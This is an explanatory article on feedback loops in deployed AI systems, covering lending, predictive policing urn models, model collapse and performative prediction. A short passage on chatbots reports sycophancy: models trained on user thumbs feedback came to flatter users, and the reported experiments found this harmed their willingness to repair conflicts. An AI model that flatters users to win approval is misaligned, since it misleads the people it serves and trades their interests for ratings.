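# Feedback loops in deployed AI systems: how they cause harm and how to find them before release

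## What is a feedback loop in a deployed AI system?

A feedback loop is a cycle in which a system's output affects its own later inputs, training data or targets. A thermostat is in a feedback loop because the heating it turns on changes the temperature it measures next. AI systems form feedback loops after deployment, when people outside the laboratory begin to use them. A video site's recommendations influence what people watch, and the viewing records then determine later recommendations. A bank's credit model influences who gets a loan, and the bank fits its next model to the repayment records of those borrowers.

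Such loops are common, and many are beneficial. They cause problems when the system's earlier output has influenced the data coming back and developers treat that data as independent evidence about the world.

### The cycle of training and release

Most AI systems now in use are machine-learning models, which are trained by adjusting a large set of numbers until the model's output fits a body of examples. The examples come from a particular period, and the world changes afterwards. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) gives this drift as the reason deployed models degrade. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on newer data. That data often comes from the period when the old model was in use, so it includes people's reactions to that model.

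Chatbots are a clear example of the cycle because OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates the models behind ChatGPT. Those models had five major updates in about a year. Engineers start with a base model already trained on a very large amount of text. They train it further on examples of ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses to a prompt, each response receives a rating, and training makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The rating is a reward signal, the number that training tries to raise. OpenAI combines several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.

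People cannot rate every response in a training run of this size. Developers therefore often collect a limited set of human comparisons, in which a rater sees several answers to one prompt and picks the best. They then train a second model, called a preference model, to predict those choices and supply a reward signal automatically. A known weakness of this method, as *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) points out, is that a vote records which answer the rater picked but not what the rater liked about it.

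Before release, OpenAI puts the candidate model through automated tests, safety evaluations and hands-on trials by its own experts. It then runs an A/B test, giving the new version to randomly chosen users and comparing them with users who keep the old one. The measures include thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers side by side, and patterns of use. If the company approves the model, it releases it to everyone and collects a new set of reactions. In April 2025 OpenAI used the thumbs data as an additional reward signal, so users' reactions to earlier versions helped train the next one.

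User feedback can be explicit, like a thumbs-up, or implied, as when someone keeps or deletes a model's text. Both kinds are incomplete. Frik and colleagues, working with eBay, examined 32 generative AI products that ask users for feedback. Common faults included unclear wording and feedback options that were hard to find. A developer who retrains a model on such feedback is therefore using data from the people who found the option and understood the question.

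Some developers are automating the whole feedback loop. *Fanar 2.0* (2026), a report on an Arabic generative AI system, describes such a loop for the system's image generator. The loop uses people's prompts and feedback to revise a tree of cultural concepts, which is then used to generate search queries for new training images. New images trigger another round of training, and the software releases the resulting model only if it outperforms the current one. The developers had built most of this loop by the time of the report and were still automating the rest.

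### Open and closed loops

Retraining does not by itself create a feedback loop. The distinction between the two comes from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of processes that change over time. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann et al., 2023) applies it to automated decisions by breaking the decision process into steps.

For example, a person from the wider population applies to a lender for a loan. The applicant has some real capacity to repay, θ, which nobody can observe directly. The lender sees only features x, such as a credit score, and uses a model f to predict the chance of repayment, ŷ = f(x). A rule turns the prediction into a decision d. In the simplest case, the lender approves the loan (d = 1) whenever ŷ reaches a fixed threshold. Later the lender learns the outcome y, repayment or default, and adds the pair (x, y) to the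 dataset (X, Y) that it will use to train the next model.

In an open-loop system, each step only passes its result forward, whereas in a closed-loop system the decision also changes at least one earlier step. A weather service that refits its model every night on new measurements is still an open-loop system, because its forecasts don't affect the rain. Pagan and colleagues call this an open-loop system with memory. A practical test is whether the next batch of data would have been different if the system had decided differently.

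### Five loops in one lending business

Pagan and colleagues identify five kinds of feedback loop, each named after what the decision changes, and a single lender can exhibit all five. These kinds cover every case they found in 24 papers about fairness in automated decisions, though they accept that the kinds could be divided further.

Suppose a lender's AI system turns down most applicants from one district. People there hear about it, and fewer of them apply. This is a sampling feedback loop, because the system's decisions change who applies next. In the extreme case, a group stops applying altogether, and the lender has no rejected applications from that group that could reveal the problem.

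A lending decision can also change θ, the applicant's real circumstances. A borrower who uses a loan to buy a delivery van may earn more and become better able to repay the next loan, while a refusal may force a struggling shop to close. This is an individual feedback loop.

The feature feedback loop changes x, the measurements. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score, and defaulting lowers it. Someone the lender refused gets no chance to build a record, even though their ability to repay may not have changed.

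A feedback loop can also form through the lender's own training data. The lender learns whether people repay only when it lends them money, so when it wrongly refuses an applicant, the data contain no record of the mistake. Pagan and colleagues call this the machine learning (ML) model feedback loop. They put predictive policing, the use of software to forecast where crime will occur, in the same class because police record crime where they patrol.

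In an outcome feedback loop, the prediction changes y, the outcome being predicted. A lender that considers an applicant risky may approve the loan at a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. Fybish and Susnjak (2026), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, use the same case to introduce performative prediction, which is prediction that changes the outcomes it is meant to predict. The loop closes only if the lender uses the default again, for instance as training data. Otherwise, the high rate still hurts the borrower but does not affect the next model.

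These loops can run at the same time, so one may mask or magnify the effect of another. An engineer cannot find them by reading the model's code, because they depend on how people respond to the model's decisions, such as whether a refusal discourages the applicant's neighbours from applying.

### When people respond strategically

Applicants may also study the lender's rule and adapt to it. Pagan and colleagues call this an adversarial feedback loop, though the applicants need not be dishonest. A borrower who pays down debts to qualify improves θ, while one who opens several credit lines only to lift a score changes only x. The lender sees an improved application in both cases, and even researchers often conflate the two.

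Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested how much people change their behaviour to influence an algorithm's decisions, in a field experiment with 1,557 participants in Kenya. They built a smartphone app modelled on digital credit services, which set loan limits partly from the way customers use their phones. The app paid cash instead of lending money. For example, some participants could earn up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app classified them as high earners. Participants altered outgoing messages more readily than incoming ones, and texts more readily than calls, because these were easier to change. When participants could see the rule the app used to classify them, the accuracy of standard models fell by 23% on average. The accuracy of a model designed to account for how hard each behaviour is to fake fell by about 8%.

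Real borrowers might behave differently with a loan at stake, but Björkegren and colleagues also cite reports that digital lenders' customers learn which habits raise their limits. Companies usually defend against this by keeping the rule secret and retraining from time to time. In the paper's simulations, this could perform poorly, with lender and applicants adapting to each other slowly or never settling.

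### "Positive" feedback and loops that correct errors

Engineers call a loop that amplifies a change "positive feedback" and one that dampens it "negative feedback", whether the effect is good or bad. A thermostat uses negative feedback, and a microphone howling beside its own loudspeaker is an example of positive feedback. Writers on AI sometimes use the terms to mean good and bad loops, so "self-reinforcing" is clearer than "positive". A runaway loop is a self-reinforcing loop in which a small initial difference or error grows with each round.

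Growth in a positive feedback loop can stop, and some negative loops oscillate instead of settling. Pagan and colleagues therefore prefer to look at where a system ends up. They simulated an online platform with 1,000 users in two groups and a single item to recommend, and retrained the recommendation model after every round. In each run, they isolated one loop and chose starting conditions that would make its effect easy to see.

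| Loop | Assumption in the simulation | Where the system ended up |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Users who get no recommendation leave, and each newcomer is likelier to belong to the larger group | One group fell from 504 users to 89 |
| Individual | A recommendation raises interest in the item, and its absence lowers interest | Interests polarised and the gap between the groups widened |
| Feature | The platform at first underestimates one group's interest, then receives accurate new information | The underestimate disappeared |
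| ML model | The platform records reactions only to items it has recommended | Predictions became accurate quickly for one group and much later for the other |
| Outcome | A recommendation makes a click 20% likelier, and its absence makes one 20% less likely | Predictions settled about 0.2 away from real interest, on a scale from 0 to 1 |

The feature loop removed an initial bias because the simulated platform kept receiving accurate information about what users liked. A platform without that information might not get the same result. The simulations show what each loop can do under stated assumptions, but they do not estimate how often real platforms meet those assumptions.

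*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes an experiment with real people. Fifty participants glanced at sets of 12 faces and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but participants answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition model trained on their answers gave "sad" for 65% of new sets. A fresh group of people, who answered "sad" 49.9% of the time at the outset, then completed 300 trials in which they saw the model's answer after giving their own. The answers they gave before seeing the model's shifted to 56% "sad" on average and 61% by the last block of trials.

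The jump from 53% to 65% had a statistical cause. When Glickman and Sharot trained the model on accurate labels with a three-point bias towards "sad", the bias stayed at three points. When they used random labels with the same bias, the model answered "sad" every time, because the slightly more common answer is always the best guess when labels are random. A small bias can therefore grow most when the human data is noisy. The experiment covered only one cycle of the loop, without retraining the model on the second group's answers. They also found that working with an accurate AI improved people's judgement.

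### Why the harm is sociotechnical

"Sociotechnical" describes a technology together with the people, organisations and rules around it. Chen and Metcalf, in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, trace the term to a study of a coal mine by researchers from Britain's Tavistock Institute after the Second World War. New machinery should have raised output per worker, but discontent and slowdowns were wiping out the gains. The miners had worked in small, stable teams paid by the weight of coal they dug. The machines needed large crews and merged everyone's output into one figure. The researchers concluded that the owner had to treat the machinery and the miners' social life as a single system.

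A modern parallel is Sepsis Watch, a program that Duke University Hospital uses to help clinicians catch sepsis, a deadly condition that is hard to diagnose. Its designers modelled physicians' diagnostic skill but overlooked the nurses and technicians, who ended up doing most of the work of running the program and interpreting its output. According to research that Chen and Metcalf summarise, the tool was effective partly because those staff reorganised their work around it.

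Safety engineers make this point more generally. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that safety is an emergent property, meaning that it arises from the way components interact, and that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. ("AUC" is a common measure of a model's predictive accuracy.) In the lender's case, the model may score well on test data and staff may follow policy exactly, while applicants from one district stop appearing without anyone noticing.

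A prediction can prevent or help cause the outcome it predicts, depending on how people respond to it. Fybish and Susnjak give an example of each from hospitals. A warning that a patient is likely to be readmitted soon after discharge can prompt follow-up care that prevents the readmission. But doctors warned that a patient is likely to die may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. If the hospital responded to that second warning with more intensive care, the same model might save lives.

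Record-keeping matters as much. Suppose the hospital logs that its high-risk patients stayed well after discharge but does not log the nurses' weekly phone calls to them. A model retrained on those records will rate similar patients as low risk, and the nurses may stop calling them. The model's code would not reveal this danger, so a hazard analysis (a structured search, before an accident, for ways a system could cause loss) has to include the nurses and the log.

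### Kinds of harm

Pagan and colleagues' scheme describes how a loop works but not who it harms. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) provide a widely applicable list of harms in *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*. They reviewed 172 papers and frameworks and sorted the harms they found into five categories. The categories overlap, and one system can cause several kinds of harm at once.

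Representational harms reinforce the subordination of social groups, for example through stereotypes. Shelby and colleagues cite a finding that online searches for first names associated with Black people brought up a greater share of advertisements containing the word "arrest" than searches for names associated with white people. If viewers clicked on those advertisements more often, and the software favoured advertisements that drew clicks, it would show them more often and strengthen the association. This loop is hypothetical, but ordinary click-based ranking could produce it.

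Allocative harms occur when a system withholds opportunities, resources or information from historically marginalised groups. Credit scoring is one example. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) used the credit reports of 50 million US consumers and found that a widely used credit score predicted default 7% to 9% less well for minority and low-income mortgage applicants. Training separate models for each group barely helped. Differences in the credit files, such as few past loans or a short history, explained about half of the gap. People with little access to credit today will have thin files tomorrow, and Blattner and Nelson suggest calling this persistence "credit score hysteresis". They measured the gap in accuracy directly, but the cycle over time is their interpretation.

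A system causes quality-of-service harms when it works worse for some groups than for others. One study in the review found that speech recognition software got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Pagan and colleagues use the example of non-native speakers to describe how a feedback loop can entrench such a gap. When a voice assistant keeps misunderstanding people, they stop using it. The developer then collects recordings mainly from the remaining users, and the next version may work even less well for those who left.

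Interpersonal harms occur when technology damages relations between people, or a person's sense of self and agency. Chatbots that flatter their users are a recent example. The review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises experiments that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026. Flattering answers made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, yet people trusted and preferred the chatbot that flattered them. A developer that trains on users' preferences would therefore reward the flattery that did the damage.

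Societal harms affect whole institutions, cultures or bodies of knowledge, and often no single incident reveals them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that people and chatbots, by learning from each other and trusting each other too much, could entrench confident false beliefs across a population. In its simulations, the variety of ideas shrank well before beliefs locked in, which would make falling variety an early warning. In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the paper found drops in the variety of concepts that coincided with the release of new model versions, which it reports as partial support for the hypothesis. But falling variety does not show that false beliefs have become entrenched, and a new release can change what people use a chatbot for as well as what they think.

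## How can a system that learns from its own results become wrong?

Predictive policing is a standard example of a runaway loop. The systems discussed here forecast the risk of crime by place, not by person. They divide a city into small squares, estimate the risk in each, and give patrol officers a daily map of the riskiest ones. Officers record the crimes they find there, and those records help produce later maps.

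The best-known product was PredPol, which borrowed its model from seismology, where one earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks nearby. PredPol estimated the crime rate in square r at time t as

λᵣ(t) = μᵣ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)).

Here μᵣ is a steady background rate, and the sum runs over past incidents in the square, which occurred at times tᵢ. The number θ sets how strongly each incident raises the forecast, and ω sets how quickly that effect fades. The model's only inputs are the type, place and time of recorded incidents. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues point out in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) that such a model predicts where incidents will be recorded, which may not be where crime happens.

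Ensign and colleagues divide the records into discovered incidents, which officers find on patrol (such as a drug deal on a street corner), and reported incidents, which residents call in (such as a burglary). Residents can call from anywhere, but officers can discover crime only where they go, so the forecasts determine where discovered incidents can appear. A discovered incident is like a repayment record at a bank, which exists only for people who got a loan.

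### The urn model

To isolate the effect of discovered incidents, Ensign and colleagues imagine one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn of coloured balls stands for the records, with a red ball for each incident logged in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day follows the same steps:

1. Draw a ball at random and put it back. The officer visits A if it is red and B if it is black.
2. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to the true crime rate of that area.
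3. If the officer finds one, add another ball of the same colour.

The share of red balls is both the system's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes to A the next day. Ideally, each area's share of patrols would equal its share of crime. The assumptions are generous in that the officer has no prejudices and finds crime at exactly the true rate.

Suppose the two areas have equal crime rates, so patrols should split evenly. The urn settles on a lasting split determined by chance and the starting records. The final share of red balls is a random draw from the beta distribution Beta(n_A, n_B), where n_A and n_B are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with one of each, every split is equally likely.

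A long history makes the outcome less random but no more accurate. Ensign and colleagues used police records from two areas of Oakland, California, with 609 and 379 past incidents. An urn that started with those counts, with red balls for the first area, would stay close to 62% red even if the two areas had identical crime rates. Further patrols would not correct this imbalance, because the records determine where police patrol and therefore where new data comes from.

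Now suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. A's true share of crime is 10/21, or 47.6%, but in the long run all patrols go to B. A visit to B is slightly more likely than a visit to A to add a ball to the urn, and each added ball makes another visit to B more likely, so B's small advantage grows.

The drift can be very slow. In this urn, the number of red balls grows roughly as the number of black balls raised to the power 10/11. For A's share of patrols to fall from half to a tenth, the number of black balls would have to grow by a factor of 9¹¹, or about 31 billion. Forgetting old records speeds up the drift, and PredPol trained on a limited window of recent data. Ensign and colleagues therefore ran urns in which each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. They used estimated rates of drug crime in Oakland, which were further apart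 than the 10% and 11% in this example. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urns converged on sending every patrol to the area with more crime. That area's correct share was 57% or 61%, depending on which area they compared it with.

### Adding residents' reports

Police forces usually have records of both the incidents officers discover and those residents report. Ensign and colleagues give discovered incidents a weight w_d and reported incidents a weight w_r, where the two weights add up to 1. They assume that residents report crime in proportion to its true rate.

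Let x be the share of patrols that go to A. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, an average day adds these amounts to the records:

- Area A: 0.10 × w_r + 0.10 × w_d × x
- Area B: 0.11 × w_r + 0.11 × w_d × (1 − x)

The urn settles at the point where A's share of the new records equals x, because new records then leave the proportions unchanged. Solving for x gives

x = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − κs].

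Here s is A's true share of crime, 10/21 or about 47.6%, and κ is the total weighted rate of reports divided by the weighted difference between the two rates of discovery. If both kinds of incident have equal weight, κ = (0.5 × 0.21)/(0.5 × 0.01) = 21. A's share of patrols is then x = 11 − √(121 − 10), or about 46.4%, which is close to its true share of crime. If reports have a weight of only 0.05, κ falls to about 1.1 and A gets about 29% of patrols.

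| Weight of residents' reports | Share of patrols sent to A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6% (the true share of crime) |
| 0.5 | 46.4% |
| 0.2 | 43.0% |
| 0.05 | 29.0% |
| 0.01 | 9.0% |
| 0 | 0% |

Even a small flow of independent reports keeps A from losing all its patrols, but some error remains. The error grows with the difference in crime rates, which is a problem for predictive policing because forecasts are most useful when areas differ. With rates of 10% and 20% and equal weights, A gets 26.8% of patrols instead of 33.3%. Under this formula, the risk also seems greatest for offences that residents seldom report, since nearly all records of these offences come from patrols.

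### Correcting the inputs

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that filters the data going into the forecasting software without changing the software. The filter discards a larger share of the incidents discovered in areas that are patrolled more often. If A gets 90% of patrols and B gets 10%, the filter discards 90% of the incidents discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B.

With crime rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, the officer discovers an average of 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.09 incidents a day in A, and the filter keeps 0.009. In B the officer discovers 0.1 × 0.11 = 0.011, and the filter keeps 0.0099. The remaining records have the same 10 to 11 ratio as the true crime rates, even though the officer patrols A nine times as often as B. Survey statisticians use the same principle when they give less weight to people they were more likely to sample. The filter keeps all residents' reports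 because they do not depend on where the officer went.

Ensign and colleagues also tested the filter in year-long simulations of PredPol, running each one 300 times. Each area's share of patrols fluctuated around the correct figure with the filter, but varied widely between runs and did not settle at that figure without it.

The correction relies on officers discovering crime, and residents reporting it, at rates that match the true crime rates. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime, and say the correction might fail when it does. The correction also requires some patrols in every area, so that there are records to reweight.

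### Simulations in Oakland and Baltimore

Ensign and colleagues built on an earlier simulation from Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016), which used drug-crime records from the Oakland police. The records showed about 200 times more drug arrests in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods than elsewhere. Lum and Isaac estimated actual drug use by applying a national health survey to a synthetic population with Oakland's demographic make-up. The estimated rate was fairly uniform across the city.

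They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, although estimated drug use was about the same. In this part of the study, the software reproduced a bias already in the records. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the software sent them, and added those extra incidents to the data for later forecasts. The algorithm then forecast a growing share of crime in the targeted areas.

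The 20% figure was an assumption, and The Markup (2021) notes that the study did not use predictions PredPol had made. Another objection was that PredPol used crime reports, not arrests. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data was a version of the department's crime reports. But drug offences seldom have a victim who calls the police, so even "reports" of them depend heavily on where officers patrol. The study's result may therefore not carry over to burglary.

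*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compares PredPol with hot-spot policing, the simpler method it was meant to improve on. Hot-spot policing sends officers to places with a high density of past crime. The study used 207,447 crime records from Baltimore and tested two versions of hot-spot policing, one using the last month of records and the other using at least a year.

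Semsar and colleagues simulated eight combinations of officer numbers, reporting and crime types, 20 times each. Each run started with a year of past records and then simulated 300 days. Every day, the software placed 40 or 400 officers, who detected some of the crimes that Baltimore had recorded for that day. One officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a given crime, and two officers had a 75% chance between them. In half of the combinations, residents also reported 40% of crimes. The software added only the detected and reported crimes to its records before forecasting the next day's crime.

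On average over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in five settings for share of police, and in six for police relative to crime. But its bias grew faster than the hot-spot methods' bias on most measures. Inequality between individual neighbourhoods grew in all eight settings under PredPol, compared with six under the one-month method and three under the long-history method. By the last day, the long-history method was the most accurate in six settings. A short trial could therefore favour PredPol even if it would do worse over several years.

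When the simulation used all types of crime, PredPol sent a growing share of police to mostly White neighbourhoods in most settings, but when it used only aggravated assaults, the share sent to mostly Black neighbourhoods grew. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most simulations, so a shift towards White ones could narrow the racial gap for a while. Semsar and colleagues warn that a longer run might open a gap in the other direction. The Oakland result is therefore not a general rule about which group a feedback loop will harm.

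The simulation assumed that Baltimore's recorded crimes were all the crimes that had occurred, that every neighbourhood had the same reporting rate, and that patrols did not deter anyone. The uniform reporting rate is a serious simplification. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues that relied on victims' reports. In it, districts where people reported less crime got fewer predicted hot spots than their actual crime warranted. Residents' reports can therefore introduce their own bias, even if they limit a runaway loop.

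Researchers also disagree about whether the data or the algorithm causes the bias. Chapman, Grylls and colleagues generated random crime data and found that predictive policing algorithms still created biased feedback loops. Semsar and colleagues object that the simulation sent police only to the ten top-ranked regions. Some regions had to rank highest even if all had the same crime rate, so the hot spots may have come from the limit on police numbers. In Baltimore, changing either the algorithm or the data changed the outcome.

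### What field studies measured

Most of this evidence comes from simulations, which can show that a loop follows from certain assumptions but not that those assumptions hold in a real city. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) make this objection in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* and add that most place-based systems use crimes reported by the public. They tested for bias with data from a randomised trial in three Los Angeles Police Department divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol.

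In a randomized experiment, police officers received a daily map of 20 squares, each 500 feet on a side, chosen by forecasting burglary, car theft and theft from cars. PredPol's algorithm chose the squares on some days and a human analyst on others, and the officers were not told which. The racial make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. About twice as many arrests occurred in the algorithm's squares as in the analysts' squares, but more crime occurred there too. Arrests per crime were similar in two of the three police divisions and lower under the algorithm in the third.

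Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, criticises the decision to count arrests for every kind of offence. In the Foothill division, property crimes made up only 10.7% of arrests during the deployment, while minor "quality of life" offences made up over 41%, so most of the arrests had little to do with the crimes the software was forecasting. Isaac, who co-wrote the Oakland study, adds that finding no significant difference does not prove there was none.

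The trial was also a limited test for feedback. It compared the algorithm with analysts who might have had the same biases, switching between them from day to day. If patrols were gradually distorting the crime records, both the algorithm and the analysts could have used those records, and the comparison could have missed the problem. Semsar and colleagues also note that the trial did not examine where police became concentrated after long-term use.

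Other field trials mostly asked whether the patrols reduced crime:

- **Los Angeles:** The original analysis of the trial was Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*. At average patrol times, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts', but Brantingham and colleagues say the data was too imprecise to establish that the algorithm did better.
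- **Shreveport, Louisiana:** A randomised trial by the research organisation RAND found no meaningful drop in property crime, according to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*.
- **Philadelphia:** Patrols in marked cars reduced property crime by 31%, but that amounted to only three crimes over three months in three patrolled squares. The trial's co-author Jerry Ratcliffe gave these figures at a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025).
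- **Pittsburgh:** Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020), in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, alternated patrols between halves of each police zone for a year. Serious violent crime was 25.3% lower in the hot spots with extra patrols, and they found no evidence of excess arrests of minorities. They stress that this depended on officers engaging with residents and avoiding aggressive enforcement.

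These trials matter because the urn model leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent burglaries and the system uses burglary reports, a patrolled area will have fewer new records, and later forecasts will send fewer officers there instead of more.

In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) found signs of both effects in a large US jurisdiction that used PredPol. In November 2019 the police added two types of burglary to the data behind their maps, which changed the squares that officers received. PredPol kept calculating the old set without sending it out, so Jabri could compare squares that officers had been told to patrol with similar ones that the software had picked but officers had not seen.

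Serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 squares per shift, or roughly 30%. Calls about gunshots rose by 0.5 to 0.6 per 1,000, a large increase for such a rare event. Both were among the inputs to PredPol's forecasts, so patrols lowered some of the counts used to direct them and raised another. Traffic incidents, which officers often record at their discretion, also appeared to rise, though the evidence was weaker. PredPol did not use traffic incidents as an input there, but a system that did could send officers back to where they had made the most stops.

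Jabri also found that arrests for serious violent crime fell among white people but not significantly among Black people, and that Black people accounted for a disproportionate share of the extra traffic arrests. The study had no data on officers' movements and did not examine whether these effects changed later forecasts. It is good evidence that patrols change the records, and that the direction of the change depends on the type of crime. None of these field studies followed a system through repeated updates and compared its forecasts with an independent measure of crime, so the evidence for runaway growth still comes from mathematics and simulation.

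Ordinary accuracy tests are unlikely to fill this gap. A review presented at the National Academies workshop found 161 studies of place-based prediction. Only six were randomised field tests, and the other 155 tested forecasts against past data. If that data reflects where police patrolled, a forecast can score well by predicting patrols rather than crime. The question is still relevant because, according to speakers at the workshop, similar methods were becoming part of everyday police software even as the name "predictive policing" was falling out of use.

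### Models trained on text from earlier models

A system can contaminate its own data even when it doesn't send anyone out to collect it. Lum and Isaac give the example of Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu outbreaks from people's searches and predicted too many cases from 2011 to 2014. Many people blame Google's search suggestions, which had begun offering flu-related queries to people who did not have flu.

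Generative AI can create a similar loop on a much larger scale. Developers train language models on text from the web, and *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) describes the web as increasingly full of AI-generated material that readers can't tell from human writing. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that repeated training on such output can degrade models, an effect they called model collapse. Rare cases, or the tails of a distribution, are particularly vulnerable.

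Suppose one document in a collection of 1,000 is about a rare disease. A model learns the collection's proportions perfectly and writes 1,000 new documents. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, a model trained only on the new documents cannot recover the missing topic. If every later model is trained the same way on 1,000 documents from the one before, the chance that the disease has disappeared reaches about 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten.

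This loss comes from sampling alone, and real models add other errors. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three sources of error that build up over generations: the limited sample of data, the limits of what a model can represent, and imperfections in how it is trained. The review concludes that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic (model-generated) data.

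However, developers can keep the original data. *Is model collapse inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) argued for adding synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing it. In the disease example, the original document would stay in the collection permanently, and each new batch would matter less as the collection grew. The second batch makes up half of the collection, the third makes up a third, and so on, so the variances of the random errors they add shrink as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Those fractions never add up to more than two-thirds. If each batch replaced the last, every round would add the full variance of its error.

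Keeping the data does not guarantee accuracy. As in the urn with equal crime rates, the disease never disappears from the growing collection, but its share can settle above or below the true figure. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Barzilai and Shamir that avoiding collapse requires further mathematical conditions even when data accumulates. It also cites findings that stability depends on how good the first model was and how much real data remains in the mix.

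The amount of real data also matters in image generation. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies diffusion models, which many image generators use, trained on a mixture of fresh real samples and the previous model's output. When only 10% of the data in each round was fresh, errors accumulated and the model's output drifted away from the real distribution. Fresh data has much the same role here as residents' reports have in the urn model, where a weight of 0.05 also left a large error.

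Researchers disagree over whether collapse is avoidable partly because they define it differently. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* counts a model as collapsed if its errors are much larger than if it had been trained on the same amount of natural data. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) defines collapse as a decline in performance on test examples kept out of training. A model could avoid that decline and still lose rare knowledge that the test did not cover.

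That second paper also proposes a safer way to use synthetic data. In each round, the method generates a large pool of candidate questions, selects those that target the current model's weaknesses, and gets the answers from a strong, verified source. It then trains a fresh copy of the same base model on all the verified data collected so far. Errors in one model's answers therefore don't automatically become the next model's training data, but the method depends on a trustworthy source of answers.

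*SynthSentry* (2026) points out that such remedies assume the developer controls the loop, knows which model generated the data, or has reliable labels. A police department can apply Ensign and colleagues' filter because it knows where it sent its patrols. A developer collecting text from the web often doesn't know which pages a model wrote, so they can't tell how much of the data is independent of earlier models.

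## What happens when a prediction changes the outcome it predicts?

Many predictions change their own outcomes because people act on them. If a burglary forecast sends police patrols to an area and they deter burglars, the burglary counts used in later forecasts fall. A self-defeating prediction makes the predicted event less likely. If a traffic app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and the road fills up. A self-fulfilling prediction makes the event more likely. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the traffic and video examples and traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would alter the economy and so invalidate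 itself.

In medicine, the readmission warning described earlier can be self-defeating, and the prognosis of death can be self-fulfilling. Neither term indicates whether the prediction helped the patient. A warning that prevents a readmission looks like a mistake in the records, while a prognosis that contributes to a death looks correct.

### How retraining can switch off a useful alarm

Suppose a hospital's AI system flags 1,000 patients, of whom 300 would deteriorate without treatment. Staff treat all 1,000, and the treatment prevents half of the deteriorations. The hospital's records then show 150 deteriorations and 850 apparent false alarms, although 150 of those 850 patients stayed well only because staff treated them.

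The hospital then retrains the model on these records. The records leave out the early treatment that kept patients well, so the new model estimates that similar patients have a 15% risk. The alarm sounds only at 20% or above, so it stops warning staff about them. None of the next 1,000 such patients gets the early treatment, and 300 deteriorate.

If the hospital retrains only on its latest patients, the estimate returns to 30% and the alarm turns back on, until the next update switches it off. Pooling all the records makes the estimate less erratic and keeps it around 20%, but in the long run about one group of patients in three still gets no alarm.

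Liley and colleagues analysed this kind of "naive updating" mathematically in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020). They found that a risk score may eventually alternate between two values, as it does here, or settle at a value that matches the patient's risk after staff have responded to the score. In both cases the score no longer measures the risk a patient would face if staff did not respond to it, which is what they need to know when deciding whom to treat.

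### The theory of performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, set out a general theory of predictions that change their outcomes. Ordinary machine-learning theory assumes that the data comes from a fixed source, whichever model the developer chooses. Perdomo and colleagues let the data depend on the model. They write θ for the numbers that training adjusts and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that appears once people act on that model. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's error on a case z, its performative risk is

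PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

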